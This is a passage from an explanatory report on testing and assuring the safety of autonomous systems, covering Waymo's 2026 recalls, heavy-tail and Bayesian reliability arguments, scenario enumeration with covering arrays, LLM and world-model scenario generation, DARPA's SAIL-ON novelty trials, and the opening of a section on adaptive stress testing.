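Cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but three days later three cars drove into lanes coned off for construction, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway trips "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed the new recall on 19 November.

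The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events, so a regulator that looked only at crashes would have had no reason to act. Waymo's favourable comparison does not cover freeways.

The recall over officers directing traffic, filed on the same day, did follow a collision. A car had obeyed an officer's signal, and then something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Designers know that police officers direct traffic, but it is much harder to anticipate everything that can happen partway through a signal.

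### The heavy-tail argument

Developers usually respond to such events by fixing each problem as it appears. Whether this makes a fleet much safer depends on how many kinds of problem there are, as Koopman argued in a 2018 paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when rare kinds of event are so numerous that together they make up a large share of the total.

Two hypothetical fleets each meet a surprise, something their designers did not prepare for, once per million miles. One fleet's surprises come in 10 equally common kinds, and the other's in 100,000. Each fleet drives 100 million miles, and its engineers perfectly fix how the vehicles handle every kind of surprise they meet.

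| | 10 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of any one kind | Once per 10 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in 100 million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds seen | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Kinds still unseen | None | About 99,900, or 99.9% |
| Surprises per million miles after the repairs | Almost 0 | 0.999 |

In the first fleet, the chance of missing a particular kind of surprise is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000, so its engineers have nearly finished. In the second fleet, almost every surprise is new, and a hundred successful repairs reduce the surprise rate by only 0.1 per cent. The two fleets had the same surprise rate before the repairs, so nobody could have used that figure to tell them apart.

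If one surprise in a hundred killed somebody, surprises alone would cause one death per 100 million miles, close to the American average for human drivers. The second fleet would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve that rate through repairs. Waymo drove roughly 170 million miles in the year to June 2026, and would need about 400 years to cover that distance at the same pace.

A few kinds of real-world surprise occur often and a great many occur very rarely, so early fixes bring large gains and later ones bring less and less. Engineers can get some idea of how far along they are from how often new kinds still appear, a rate that Good-Turing estimation can quantify.

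The argument also depends on what counts as one kind of situation. If every arrangement of cones is a separate kind, there are millions, but a car that has properly learned what a closed lane is can handle most of them after one repair. Waymo argues along these lines that its cars could not have such low crash rates unless they could handle the many hard situations that human drivers meet. This is a fair point about past driving, since the crash rate already includes every surprise that led to a crash, whether the tail was heavy or not, but it is less reassuring about a new city.

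Waymo's recalls fit the heavy-tail picture only in part. School-bus violations had at least two causes, a software conflict and a wrong answer from a person, and the construction-zone recall also lists more than one cause. This suggests that a single listed hazard can cover several kinds of failure. But the repeated entries into closed lanes could also mean that Waymo fixed one common failure badly. That would be a simpler problem, and more driving would help solve it because the failure would recur.

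### Adding earlier evidence to the miles

The zero-failure formula leaves out what engineers learned before a car's first mile by analysing the design, running simulations and watching earlier versions drive. Bayesian inference can include this evidence. The assessor expresses it as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and then updates the prior with the road results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution, and an optimistic guess about its shape can produce most of the confidence that appears to come from the miles.

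Researchers at City, University of London helped to develop *conservative Bayesian inference* for safety-critical software. It requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "the earlier evidence makes us 90% sure that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate". Many distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p* be the highest rate the assessor would accept. If the car drives n miles without a death, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p*. The good possibility is then as bad as the statement allows, and the bad possibility is as hard as it can be to distinguish from an acceptable car. The probability that the car is acceptable is at least

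θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)^n]

Here p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is a tenth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car's death rate is no higher than ε needs about 76 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that the car is no worse than human drivers. One who starts out 70% sure needs 214 million, and one who starts out 50% sure needs 300 million. The last figure is higher than RAND's 275 million because the two methods calculate different things. The zero-failure formula gives the distance that a car with an unacceptable rate would rarely complete without a death, while the Bayesian method gives the probability that this car's rate is acceptable.

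Strong earlier evidence can therefore replace much of the driving, but the assessor must justify the 90%. Miles driven by the previous software release help only if the new release is known to be no worse, and Waymo's August 2025 release was worse around school buses. The method also becomes much stricter after a death. The assessor's statement allows the good possibility to be a car that never kills anyone, which a single death rules out. In that least favourable case, the earlier evidence then provides no support. For it to still help, the assessor must also justify assuming a minimum death rate above zero, for example by arguing that other drivers will sometimes hit even a perfect car.

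## Listing the situations a system may meet

Tests provide part of the evidence gathered before a vehicle first drives on the road, and testers have to choose which situations to include. They usually break the operating domain down into a finite list of situations. Regulators are considering this approach too. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, a catalogue of UN documents on vehicle rules, includes a January 2026 draft on identifying scenarios from an automated vehicle's operating domain.

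The method also applies to systems other than cars, such as a hypothetical delivery drone that flies over a suburb by day and night, in wind of up to 12 metres per second, and lowers parcels on a line into customers' gardens.

### From stated conditions to factors and values

A *factor* is anything about a situation that can vary and might affect how the system behaves. Car testers often look for factors with a six-layer model, which makes them less likely to overlook a whole group. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, list the layers as the road, the traffic infrastructure and its rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the environment, and communication, which includes digital maps. They add a seventh layer for the vehicle's internal state.

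The tester then divides each factor into a few values. For driverless trains, Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes a track as a chain of pieces, each with a class of length ("very short", "short" and so on), a class of curvature and a bend to the left or right. The drone's list might begin with these ten factors:

| Factor | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
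|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wind (m/s) | 0–3 | 3–6 | 6–9 | 9–12 |
| 2. Rain | None | Drizzle | Steady | Heavy |
| 3. Light | Day | Low sun | Dusk | Night |
| 4. Satellite positioning | Good | Slightly off | Intermittent | Lost |
| 5. Ground at the drop-off | Lawn | Paving | Gravel | Wooden deck |
| 6. Nearby obstacle | None | Tree | Washing line | Crane |
| 7. Person or animal below | None | Adult | Child | Dog |
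| 8. Other air traffic | None | Bird | Drone | Helicopter |
| 9. Battery charge | 75–100% | 50–75% | 25–50% | 10–25% |
| 10. Radio link | Good | Slow | Intermittent | Lost |

### From values to scenarios a simulator can run

A row of values describes a set of conditions, which becomes a scenario when the tester adds what the system is trying to do and what happens over time. Zhang and colleagues call a description in ordinary words a *functional scenario*, for example "a child walks into the garden while the drone is lowering a parcel". The tester turns this into a *logical scenario* by choosing parameters and ranges, such as a child walking at 0.5 to 2 metres per second who appears when the parcel is between 1 and 10 metres above the ground. A *concrete scenario* sets each parameter to a single value, such as a child walking at 1.2 metres per second who appears when the parcel is at 4 metres.

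Zhang and colleagues assume that a logical scenario always covers less than the functional scenario it is derived from, because nobody identifies all the relevant parameters. For example, the child in the functional scenario might be carrying an umbrella or reaching for the parcel, but the logical scenario has no parameter for either.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, explicitly include the system's task in the procedure. They list 21 behaviours, such as changing lanes or turning left across traffic, and combine each with conditions from the six layers. In their worked example, a vehicle changes lanes at night in rain, on a slippery road with lanes 3.6 metres wide, while another vehicle cuts into the target lane 1.5 seconds from a collision. To pass in these conditions, the vehicle has to keep a larger safety margin than on a dry day.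 The drone's behaviours would include taking off, cruising, lowering a parcel and abandoning a delivery, and strong wind matters in each for a different reason.

Five of the 21 behaviours belong to freight yards, which are much like warehouses. The relevant factors there include whether a loading bay is occupied, whether ground crew have signalled that it is clear, and how well the vehicle can detect the docking markers. Each site has its own rules, so a list written for one warehouse may not fit another.

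### Knowledge and data as sources

Entries for the list come from records and from what people know. Hazard analysts start from the harm and work backwards. For the drone, they would ask how releasing the parcel could hurt someone, and find that the drone might release it too early, too late or over the wrong garden. Each traffic or aviation rule suggests one test in which the system has to obey it and another in which somebody else breaks it. In workshops, pilots or drivers add cases from experience.

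These methods can produce situations that have never happened, but they depend on what the experts think of. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of such a list at Bosch. Experts had named conditions that might make a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) miss an object, including weather, reflections and objects partly hidden behind others. The researchers built a statistical model from these conditions, fitted it to recorded drives and picked out scenes that were improbable under it. The experts then reviewed 62 scenes with surprising results about missed objects, and in 33 of them they could suggest a condition that was not in the model. When the researchers added traffic density, a frequent suggestion, the number of improbable scenes fell by about a quarter.

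The same study shows that recorded data may not reveal whether a situation affects a sensor. The recordings contained 199,645 data points from motorways but only 863 from urban roads, so the researchers could not establish whether city driving had an effect. The experts had also suggested that cars carried on a trailer might cause sensor errors, but this remained untested because nobody had labelled such cars in the data.

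Carmakers can collect much more from their customers' vehicles. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes a Mercedes-Benz project in which software labels what each vehicle on the road is doing at every moment, both along its lane and across it. A search program can then find patterns such as a car that cuts in and immediately slows down. This gives realistic speeds and distances, and eventually an idea of how common each pattern is. But people define the patterns before the search, so the program may overlook behaviour that fits none of them. Crash reports, like Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes, contain little about mistakes that only a machine would make.

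Data was the most common source of situations in the 159 papers that Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed. Some of the papers' methods were automated and covered every layer of the driving environment, yet even these all left out ordinary things such as gravel, yellow lane markings, motorbikes, snow or a broken bulb in a traffic light. Temporary changes to the road received the least attention on average, although coned-off lanes later caused trouble for Waymo. The reviewers noticed the gaps because they knew about roads, so an expert who reads through a data-driven list can add a good deal with little effort.

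### Covering every pair of values

The drone's ten factors have 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to fly. *Combinatorial test design* requires only that every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, appear in at least one test.

If a situation is described by ten factors with four values each, there are 45 ways to choose two factors and 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values for each choice, which makes 720 pairs. For three factors, there are 120 choices with 64 combinations each, or 7,680 triples. Each test contains 45 pairs, so a small set of well-chosen tests can cover all 720.

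The first five factors need only 16 tests. Each five-digit code below is one test, and its digits give the values of factors 1 to 5 in order.

| | Wind 1 | Wind 2 | Wind 3 | Wind 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain 1** | 11111 | 21222 | 31333 | 41444 |
| **Rain 2** | 12234 | 22143 | 32412 | 42321 |
| **Rain 3** | 13342 | 23431 | 33124 | 43213 |
| **Rain 4** | 14423 | 24314 | 34241 | 44132 |

Across the set, each of the 16 combinations of digits appears exactly once in any two positions of the code. Writing each code twice in a row extends the set to ten factors. The test 42321 becomes 42321 42321, which means wind of 9 to 12 metres per second, drizzle, dusk, slightly wrong positioning and a lawn, with a crane nearby, an adult below, another drone in the air, a half-full battery and a good radio link.

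In the doubled codes, factors 1 and 6 always have the same digit, as do 2 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9, and 5 and 10. Twelve more tests add the missing combinations: 11111 22222, 11111 33333 and so on through every ordered pair of different digits. The complete set has 28 tests and contains all 720 pairs.

Mathematicians call such a set a *covering array*, and the drone can be covered in fewer than 28 tests. A known array covers fifteen four-valued factors in 26 tests, and deleting five of its columns leaves a 26-test array for the drone's ten factors. Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019) report in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* that seven such factors need 21 tests, so ten need at least 21. The smallest possible size is generally unknown, according to NIST, the US standards institute. Testers rarely have to work out arrays by hand. In *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*,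 Grömping counts 21,964 ready-made arrays in NIST's library, though some use many more tests than the smallest known arrays for the same factors.

### The evidence for stopping at pairs or triples

The case for this method is that a few factors are usually enough to trigger a failure. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 of software failures in several fields. One or two factors caused most failures, progressively fewer failures needed three or more, and hardly any needed more than six. NIST therefore considers testing pairs of factors insufficient and recommends covering all combinations of four to six. In several studies, such tests found every fault that exhaustive testing found. Estimates of the share of faults that testing pairs alone can find range from about half to 97%.

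Those studies mostly concern conventional programs, in which a typical fault is a mishandled condition such as "altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2". Whether the pattern holds is much less clear for a neural network that interprets camera images, where several mild difficulties may combine to cause a failure. Some evidence suggests that combinatorial tests are useful for driving software. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool that generates them, found cases in which Baidu's Apollo software hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn. *WM-Cov* (2026), a newer tool, still counts only single values and pairs.

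The San Francisco blackout jammed the streets through a combination of four conditions, and it shows the risk of testing only pairs or triples. Five tests can cover every pair of those conditions if one test has no condition present and the other four each have a different condition missing. Eight tests can cover every triple if they are the ones with exactly one or exactly three conditions present. Neither set includes a test with all four conditions present.

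The drone might have a failure that occurs only when five conditions coincide. A child is standing at the drop-off point, so the drone hovers and waits. Strong wind drains an already low battery, which forces the drone to land elsewhere in the garden, and at dusk it does not detect the washing line. Five factors with four values each have 1,024 combinations, and each test covers exactly one. The 28 tests therefore cover at most 28 combinations, or less than 3%, and no test contains more than three of the five conditions. Covering all three-way combinations takes at least 64 tests, but even 100 tests would cover fewer than 10% of the five-way combinations.

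To be sure of including it, the tester would need at least 1,024 tests, which is feasible in simulation but expensive with a real drone. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes that testers usually combine covering arrays with other techniques such as random sampling, partly because of such failures. Random tests can hit larger combinations, although the chance of hitting any particular one is small.

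### How the list goes wrong

The most serious mistake is to leave out a factor. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between an unknown factor and an unknown combination of known factors, and combinatorial design can help only with combinations. The drone's list has a factor for wind speed but none for gusts. If gusts make the parcel swing, a tester could run all 1,048,576 combinations in steady wind and never see it swing.

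Ranges chosen for convenience can also hide a failure. Suppose the parcel swings dangerously only when the wind is between 10.8 and 11.2 metres per second. A tester who represents the range from 9 to 12 by its midpoint, 10.5, will always miss the problem. Seven of the 28 tests use this range, and drawing a random speed from it for each test would give a 63% chance of finding the problem. Wiesbrock suggests dividing a range until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within each part, but admits that this can hardly be done systematically. The tester would need to know roughly where the failures are before running the tests.

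Testing driving software only at extreme values, as some testers do, is unsafe because a system that copes with the worst cases may still fail in less extreme ones. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that failures rarely came from one extreme factor and more often from particular combinations of factors, some with long distances and modest speeds. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), all four AI-based autopilots had safety failures in cases that were not among the most critical, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in the affected types of scenario.

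Testers may also wrongly assume that factors are independent. Suppose that strong wind, heavy rain, a lost radio link and lost positioning each affect 5% of the drone's flights. If they were independent, all four would coincide on one flight in 160,000, and a tester might reasonably give the combination low priority. But if storms cause all four, and one flight in a hundred meets such a storm, the combination is 1,600 times as common. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this kind of dependence when they argue from how rarely a scenario occurs. Testers can make the opposite error, assuming a dependence that doesn't exist, when they delete combinations they think impossible. For example, low sun and heavy rain can occur together when the sun shines in under the edge of a cloud.

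A covering array also gives rare and common values similar weight, so the share of tests passed does not estimate reliability in use. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will measure 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers will measure 86%. A test set that matches Germany's ratio of cats to dogs gives 90.7%.

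Finally, testers may leave out situations beyond the stated limits because the system is not supposed to operate there. Birkemeyer and colleagues argue that tests are needed on both sides of the boundary, since the system has to recognise when it has crossed it. For example, the drone may take off in wind of 8 metres per second and meet 15 on the way. Giving every factor a fifth value, "beyond the limit", would raise the number of pairs from 720 to 1,125, which is still manageable. But this works only for stated limits, and Zhang and colleagues know of no method for defining an operating domain completely. The drone's domain does not mention kites, so a garden with a kite above it is neither clearly inside nor clearly outside, and neither set of tests will include that situation.

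## Generating situations nobody listed

The drone's list left out kites because nobody had thought of them. Test teams can reduce this problem by having something else produce the situations. Language models can write scenarios, learned simulators can generate sensor data for rare events, and evaluators can change a task without telling the system. Engineers can also design systems to respond sensibly to surprises in general, and testers can check for that without having to guess the surprise.

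### Language models that write scenarios

A language model has been trained on descriptions of far more situations than any test team has met, so it may well suggest the kite. Turning the suggestion into a test that a simulator can run takes more work. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) automated the whole process on one laptop. They tested a simulated robot in a round room with obstacles on the floor and up to 20 numbered tiles along the wall. The robot had to visit the tiles in ascending order without hitting anything. It learned to do this by trial and error in randomly arranged rooms.

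1. The prompt contains a description of the room, a description of the robot, the rules that every scenario must obey and a request for edge cases.
2. A coding model, Qwen3-Coder, writes four scenarios at a time in JSON, a structured text format. Each scenario has a name, a short description and the positions of the obstacles and tiles.
3. Ordinary software checks the format and repairs small mistakes such as a missing bracket.
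4. A second model, Nemotron, criticises each scenario. Qwen revises it and the software checks it again.
5. A simulator runs each scenario 50 times, because the robot chooses its actions partly at random.
6. A fixed rule decides what to request next. If the robot succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, had more than 24 collisions, or reached less than three-quarters of the tiles on average, Qwen writes variations on the scenario. Otherwise, Qwen receives short descriptions of recent scenarios and has to write something different.

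The researchers used a second model because Qwen approved its own work too readily. Qwen also made obstacles larger than the rules allowed when the prompt didn't describe the room, and put obstacles on the robot's starting point when the prompt didn't describe the robot.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of the scenarios written by the models with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs with one to ten randomly placed obstacles, and in 79.6% with five to ten. It succeeded less often in the model-written scenarios and hit more obstacles.

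The models may have achieved this largely by filling the room. Their scenarios usually had ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, while the randomly generated ones had fewer on average. Some of the models' scenarios broke the rules by including more than ten obstacles. A fairer comparison would use random arrangements of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, which would show whether the models' arrangements were hard for reasons other than crowding.

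Crowding might also explain why the robot generally finished the models' scenarios with a higher reward even though it failed more often, which puzzled the researchers. The robot earns a point for each correct tile, so a room with 20 tiles offers more points than a room with ten.

The scenario with the lowest reward shows why the models' descriptions need to be checked in simulation. An earlier version had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, and the robot hit obstacles 144 times in 50 runs but still finished 43 of them. According to its description, the revised version improves reliability by placing fewer obstacles near the start. In simulation, collisions fell to 89, but the robot finished only 28 runs. The revision was also meant to make the room easier, which is an odd aim for a stress test.

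These scenarios were new to the robot, but all were arrangements of parts the researchers had chosen. The JSON format has fields for obstacles and tiles but none for a wet floor or a moving obstacle. The models tended to produce circles, diamonds, T-junctions and blocking lines, and covered less of the room than random placement did. A random generator could have produced any of the permitted layouts, so the models made some layouts more likely but added no new ones. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend using both the models and random generation.

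Language models also produce a limited variety of scenarios. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies*, report that the models tend towards common patterns and have difficulty producing a value such as 51.7 instead of 50. Their program, LLMTester, therefore starts from existing scenarios and sometimes makes small random changes instead of using the model. For the drone, this suggests using a language model to propose additions to the list of factors, such as kites or gusts, and a random generator to pick the numbers. Someone would still have to model each new factor in the simulator, including details such as a kite's string.

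### Realism and coverage across generators

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, reviewed 31 studies and ten earlier surveys of scenario generation. They report that a language model can write a scenario that is valid as a file but makes no sense as traffic, and that a small change in the prompt's wording can produce a very different result. They also report that image and video generators can make scenes that look right but contain vehicles accelerating in ways no real vehicle could. They suggest building physical constraints into these generators or filtering their output.

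A filter of this kind catches a car that accelerates harder than a real car can. It is much less useful for judging whether people would behave as the scenario describes. A pedestrian walking backwards across a motorway is physically possible, and a filter strict enough to remove everything unusual would also remove the situations the tester was looking for.

The survey also scores six generators on how much of a driving system's operating domain they can represent. The score averages grades for road types, pedestrians and cyclists, road layout, interactions between road users, the user's control over the scenario and regional traffic rules.

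| Generator | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-1 | Driving video | 71% |
| Text2Scenario | Simulator files written from a description | 71% |
| TrafficComposer | Simulator scripts from text and an image | 59% |
| Genesis | Video with matching lidar data | 44% |
| SEAL | Traffic that tries to provoke conflicts | 40% |
| TrafficGen | Vehicle paths | 27% |

GAIA-1, made by the British company Wayve, got a low grade for regional rules because all its training data came from the UK. Genesis did best on that measure because its data came from Boston and Singapore, where people drive on opposite sides of the road.

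These scores are rough. The reviewers graded what each paper demonstrated on a five-step scale, and the six grades they list for SEAL actually average 43%. None of the six measures covers temporary changes such as coned-off lanes, which led to two of Waymo's recalls. Zhou and colleagues say that nobody has validated the scores as predictors of how safely a tested car will drive. A generator that scores 71% can represent a fairly wide range of conditions, but the score doesn't measure whether it will produce the dangerous ones.

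### World models that generate sensor data

A traditional driving simulator contains objects that people have built, such as a model of a lorry with a fixed size and way of moving. A *learned world model* is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what sensors will show next. In a simulation, the network generates a moment of sensor data, the driving software responds by steering or braking, the network generates the next moment to fit that response, and the loop repeats.

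In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) describes such a system. It is based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, in the form that its own cars' sensors would record. Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- They can change what the car does, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead in a situation where it had given way.
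- They can change the road layout, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe a change in words, such as a different time of day, or ask for an entirely invented scene.

Published examples of scenes generated by Waymo's model include a tornado, an elephant, a lorry facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data. Waymo considers this the most realistic use, because real footage determines the scene.

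The loop matters because many emergent situations arise from people reacting to one another. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replaying a recording is insufficient because the recorded traffic does not respond to the car. In a loop, if the car brakes for a vehicle that cuts across three lanes, the traffic behind it reacts too. Waymo says it uses this kind of simulation because it cannot find every edge case on the road.

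Developers of other robots have similar plans. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated versions, so a team can find failures before testing on real hardware.

An elephant in the street may be new to Waymo's fleet, but the world model was probably trained on many videos of elephants and many of streets. Like a language model, it recombines what it learned in training, which covers far more than any engineer's list. This is useful because unusual combinations of familiar things cause much of the trouble on the road. A world model is less reliable for an object that first appeared after its training ended, because it has no examples of how the object looks or moves.

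Realism is hardest to check in these rare scenes. Waymo says the model maintains good realism, but its announcement includes no measurements. If the fleet has never recorded an elephant, there is no lidar recording to compare the generated one with. Even when a scene is converted from dashcam video, only the camera images have a real original. A developer could test the method indirectly by withholding every recording of some less exotic event, generating that event and comparing the result with the withheld recordings. Good agreement would be encouraging, but the elephant scene would still be an extrapolation.

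### The flooded road in San Antonio

Two months after Waymo published its simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac, one of its empty cars drove into a real flood on a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. On faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be impassable, according to the recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026).

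Waymo has not published how its software performed in simulated floods, so it would be unfair to conclude that the simulation failed. But the case shows why being able to generate a flood is not enough. According to the recall documents, the software could detect the water and still respond wrongly on a faster road. A tester who tested the car only on slow residential streets might have seen it stop correctly every time. Finding the fault would have required varying both road speed and water, which is the same combination problem that covering arrays address.

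A Chinese commentary on Waymo's recalls, DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), similarly argues that situations a developer covered in training can recombine with speed, traffic and temporary signs at roadworks to produce new failures. It argues that developers should put more effort into turning each real failure into new training and test cases, and less into showing how many rare scenes they can generate.

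World models are also limited by what the tester counts as part of the system. A simulation of one car's cameras and lidar could reproduce a dark junction from the San Francisco blackout perfectly but leave out the queue for remote assistance.

### Changing the task without warning

The American military research agency DARPA took another approach in its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which ran from November 2019 to 2023. DARPA launched it because AI systems that excelled at games with fixed rules, such as chess and Go, adapted badly to changing conditions, such as unfamiliar terrain or an enemy's surprise action (DARPA, 2019). One project taught agents to play Monopoly and then changed the rules. A researcher on that project said they were in uncharted waters because "there is no science of novelty" (quoted in USC ISI, *Want to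 teach an AI novelty*).

In SAIL-ON, the people who invented the changes were separate from those who built the agents. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, who built the OpenMIND agent, credit teams at other institutions with making its objective evaluation possible. This separation partly answers the objection that any situation written into a test has already been anticipated.

The programme sorted novelties into eight classes. The examples here apply them to the delivery drone.

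| Class of novelty | Example for the drone |
|---|---|
| Object | A kite above the garden |
| Agent | A robot lawnmower |
| Action | A dog jumps up and grabs the line |
| Relation | The washing line hangs over the drop-off point instead of beside it |
| Interaction | The air pushed down by one drone makes another drone's parcel swing |
| Environment | The wind comes in gusts |
| Goal | A neighbour is trying to steal the parcel |
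| Event | A power cut turns off all the garden lights |

The classes are useful as prompts because people asked to imagine a surprise tend to think of strange objects. A list of objects alone would miss the thief and the gusts.

In a typical trial, the agent plays a series of normal games, then the evaluators introduce a change without telling it when. The change stays in place for the remaining games. The evaluators record whether and how quickly the agent reports the change, and whether it raised a false alarm beforehand. They also measure performance, for example by dividing the agent's score after the change by a reference agent's score before the change. In some trials they tell the agent that something has changed, so they can measure how well it copes separately from whether it notices.

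An agent that reports novelties on less evidence detects them sooner but raises more false alarms. Suppose the evaluators secretly replace one Monopoly die with another that has a second five in place of the six. An agent that reports a novelty after 17 rolls without a six will notice within 17 rolls of the switch, but with an ordinary die it would raise a false alarm about once every 127 rolls. If it waits for 40 rolls without a six, false alarms fall to about one in 8,800 rolls, but it may play 40 rolls with the wrong die before it notices. A driverless car faces the same choice, with more at stake. If it treats every odd sight as a novelty, it will keep stopping in traffic, and if it waits for strong evidence, it may drive into water before it reacts.

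The performance ratio alone does not show how much adaptation helped. Suppose the reference agent won 60% of its games before the change and the agent under test wins 45% afterwards, a ratio of 0.75. If the agent under test also wins 45% with its adaptation switched off, adaptation has contributed nothing. A ratio near 1 might only mean that the change was too mild to matter. Evaluators therefore need to test the agent with its adaptation switched off as well, and to choose changes that lower that version's win rate.

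### From injected surprises to natural ones

Success in these trials is evidence that an agent can notice and adapt to the kinds of change the evaluators were able to make, but there are reasons to doubt that it carries over to the road. Evaluators can test only changes that they can program into a game or simulator. A change that lasts for many games gives the agent time to learn, whereas a car that meets a flood has one attempt. Natural surprises can also arrive together, as they did in the blackout.

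The most direct way to test whether scores on injected novelties predict real incidents would be to score several software releases and check whether those with better scores later had fewer incidents caused by surprises. The comparison needs enough incidents, and the releases must drive in similar places.

A developer could check the scenario generator more quickly by running it on an old release and counting how many of that release's known later failures it finds. The generator must not have access to information about those failures. This is hard to ensure with language models, since the training data of a model trained in late 2026 may include reports of Waymo's recalls. A small number of known failures also makes the result imprecise. If a generator found three of the five situations in Waymo's recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, a 95% confidence interval for its true success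 rate would run from about 15% to 95%.

Hodge and colleagues report no such comparison, and Waymo's description of its world model does not include one. Until one exists, generated scenarios are best treated as a source of failures to investigate, because a failure in a realistic simulation is worth understanding wherever the scenario came from.

### Designing systems to react to surprises

Generators produce strange situations, but engineers still have to decide what a system should do in them. Besides broad rules and copying other drivers, Marron and colleagues propose several abilities that could help a system handle situations its designers never considered.

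*Probing* means finding out more before acting. If a large unknown object blocks a factory robot's route, the robot could look at it from another angle, search for similar pictures and push it gently. If the object turns out to be an empty cardboard box, the robot can move it aside. Designers have to plan for probing, because the robot may need an arm or a sensor that its normal work does not require.

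*Reflection* means the system keeps track of its own state and history. A robot should be able to notice that something it tried before did not work, unlike a fly that keeps hitting the same window pane. The robot in the round room lacked this ability. When obstacles boxed it in, it either kept trying until time ran out or pushed an obstacle out of the way.

Other proposals are for the system to look further ahead, for instance through a building's security cameras, and to prepare alternatives. A robotaxi that cannot finish a trip could take its passenger to a railway station or call another taxi.

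Testers can assess these abilities without relying on any particular surprise. To test reflection, they could trap the robot in many ways and measure how long it takes to stop repeating a failed action. To test probing, they could block its path with things it has never seen, some of them light boxes and others people lying down. The tests need to include people because gently pushing an unknown object could be harmful if it is a person.

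The paper also defines "unexpected" relative to a particular system. An object, event or state is unexpected if the system has no representation of that kind of thing, or has one but cannot recognise an instance of it while running. An example of the first case is a drone with no concept of a kite, and an example of the second is a drone that knows about washing lines but fails to recognise one at dusk. The two cases need different fixes. The definition compares the system with an *ontology*, a structured list of the concepts in some domain. People have to write that list too, so the definition helps find gaps between the list and the system but not gaps in the list itself.

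The paper suggests recording an object's properties separately from its class, so that a system can deal with things that fit no known class. In its simple illustration, a species is dangerous if it has big eyes, has big teeth or can crawl. A system using this rule could treat a snake as dangerous even if it had no category for snakes, but it would also treat a baby as dangerous. Rules general enough to catch unknown dangers will misjudge some harmless things, so testers need to measure false alarms here as well.

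Marron and colleagues compiled these ideas from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a student workshop. They call the list preliminary and report no experiments. Experience with robotaxis has since exposed at least one omission. Marron and colleagues raise good questions about whom a system should contact for help, what skills the helper needs and what information to send, but they don't consider how many other systems might need the same helper at the same moment.

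## Searching for failures: stress testing and rare-event simulation

A generator can produce thousands of strange scenarios, but a well-built system will handle nearly all of them. *Stress testing* is a search for the conditions under which a system fails. A search program runs a simulation, measures how close the system came to failing, and uses the result to choose the next test. Hodge and colleagues' laptop framework did this with a fixed rule. Researchers in aviation and driving have developed more systematic searches and statistical methods for estimating how often a system would fail in use.

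### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any system will fail if its surroundings are hostile enough. An oncoming driver, for example, can always swerve into a car's lane at the last moment. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore look for the most likely way a failure could happen.

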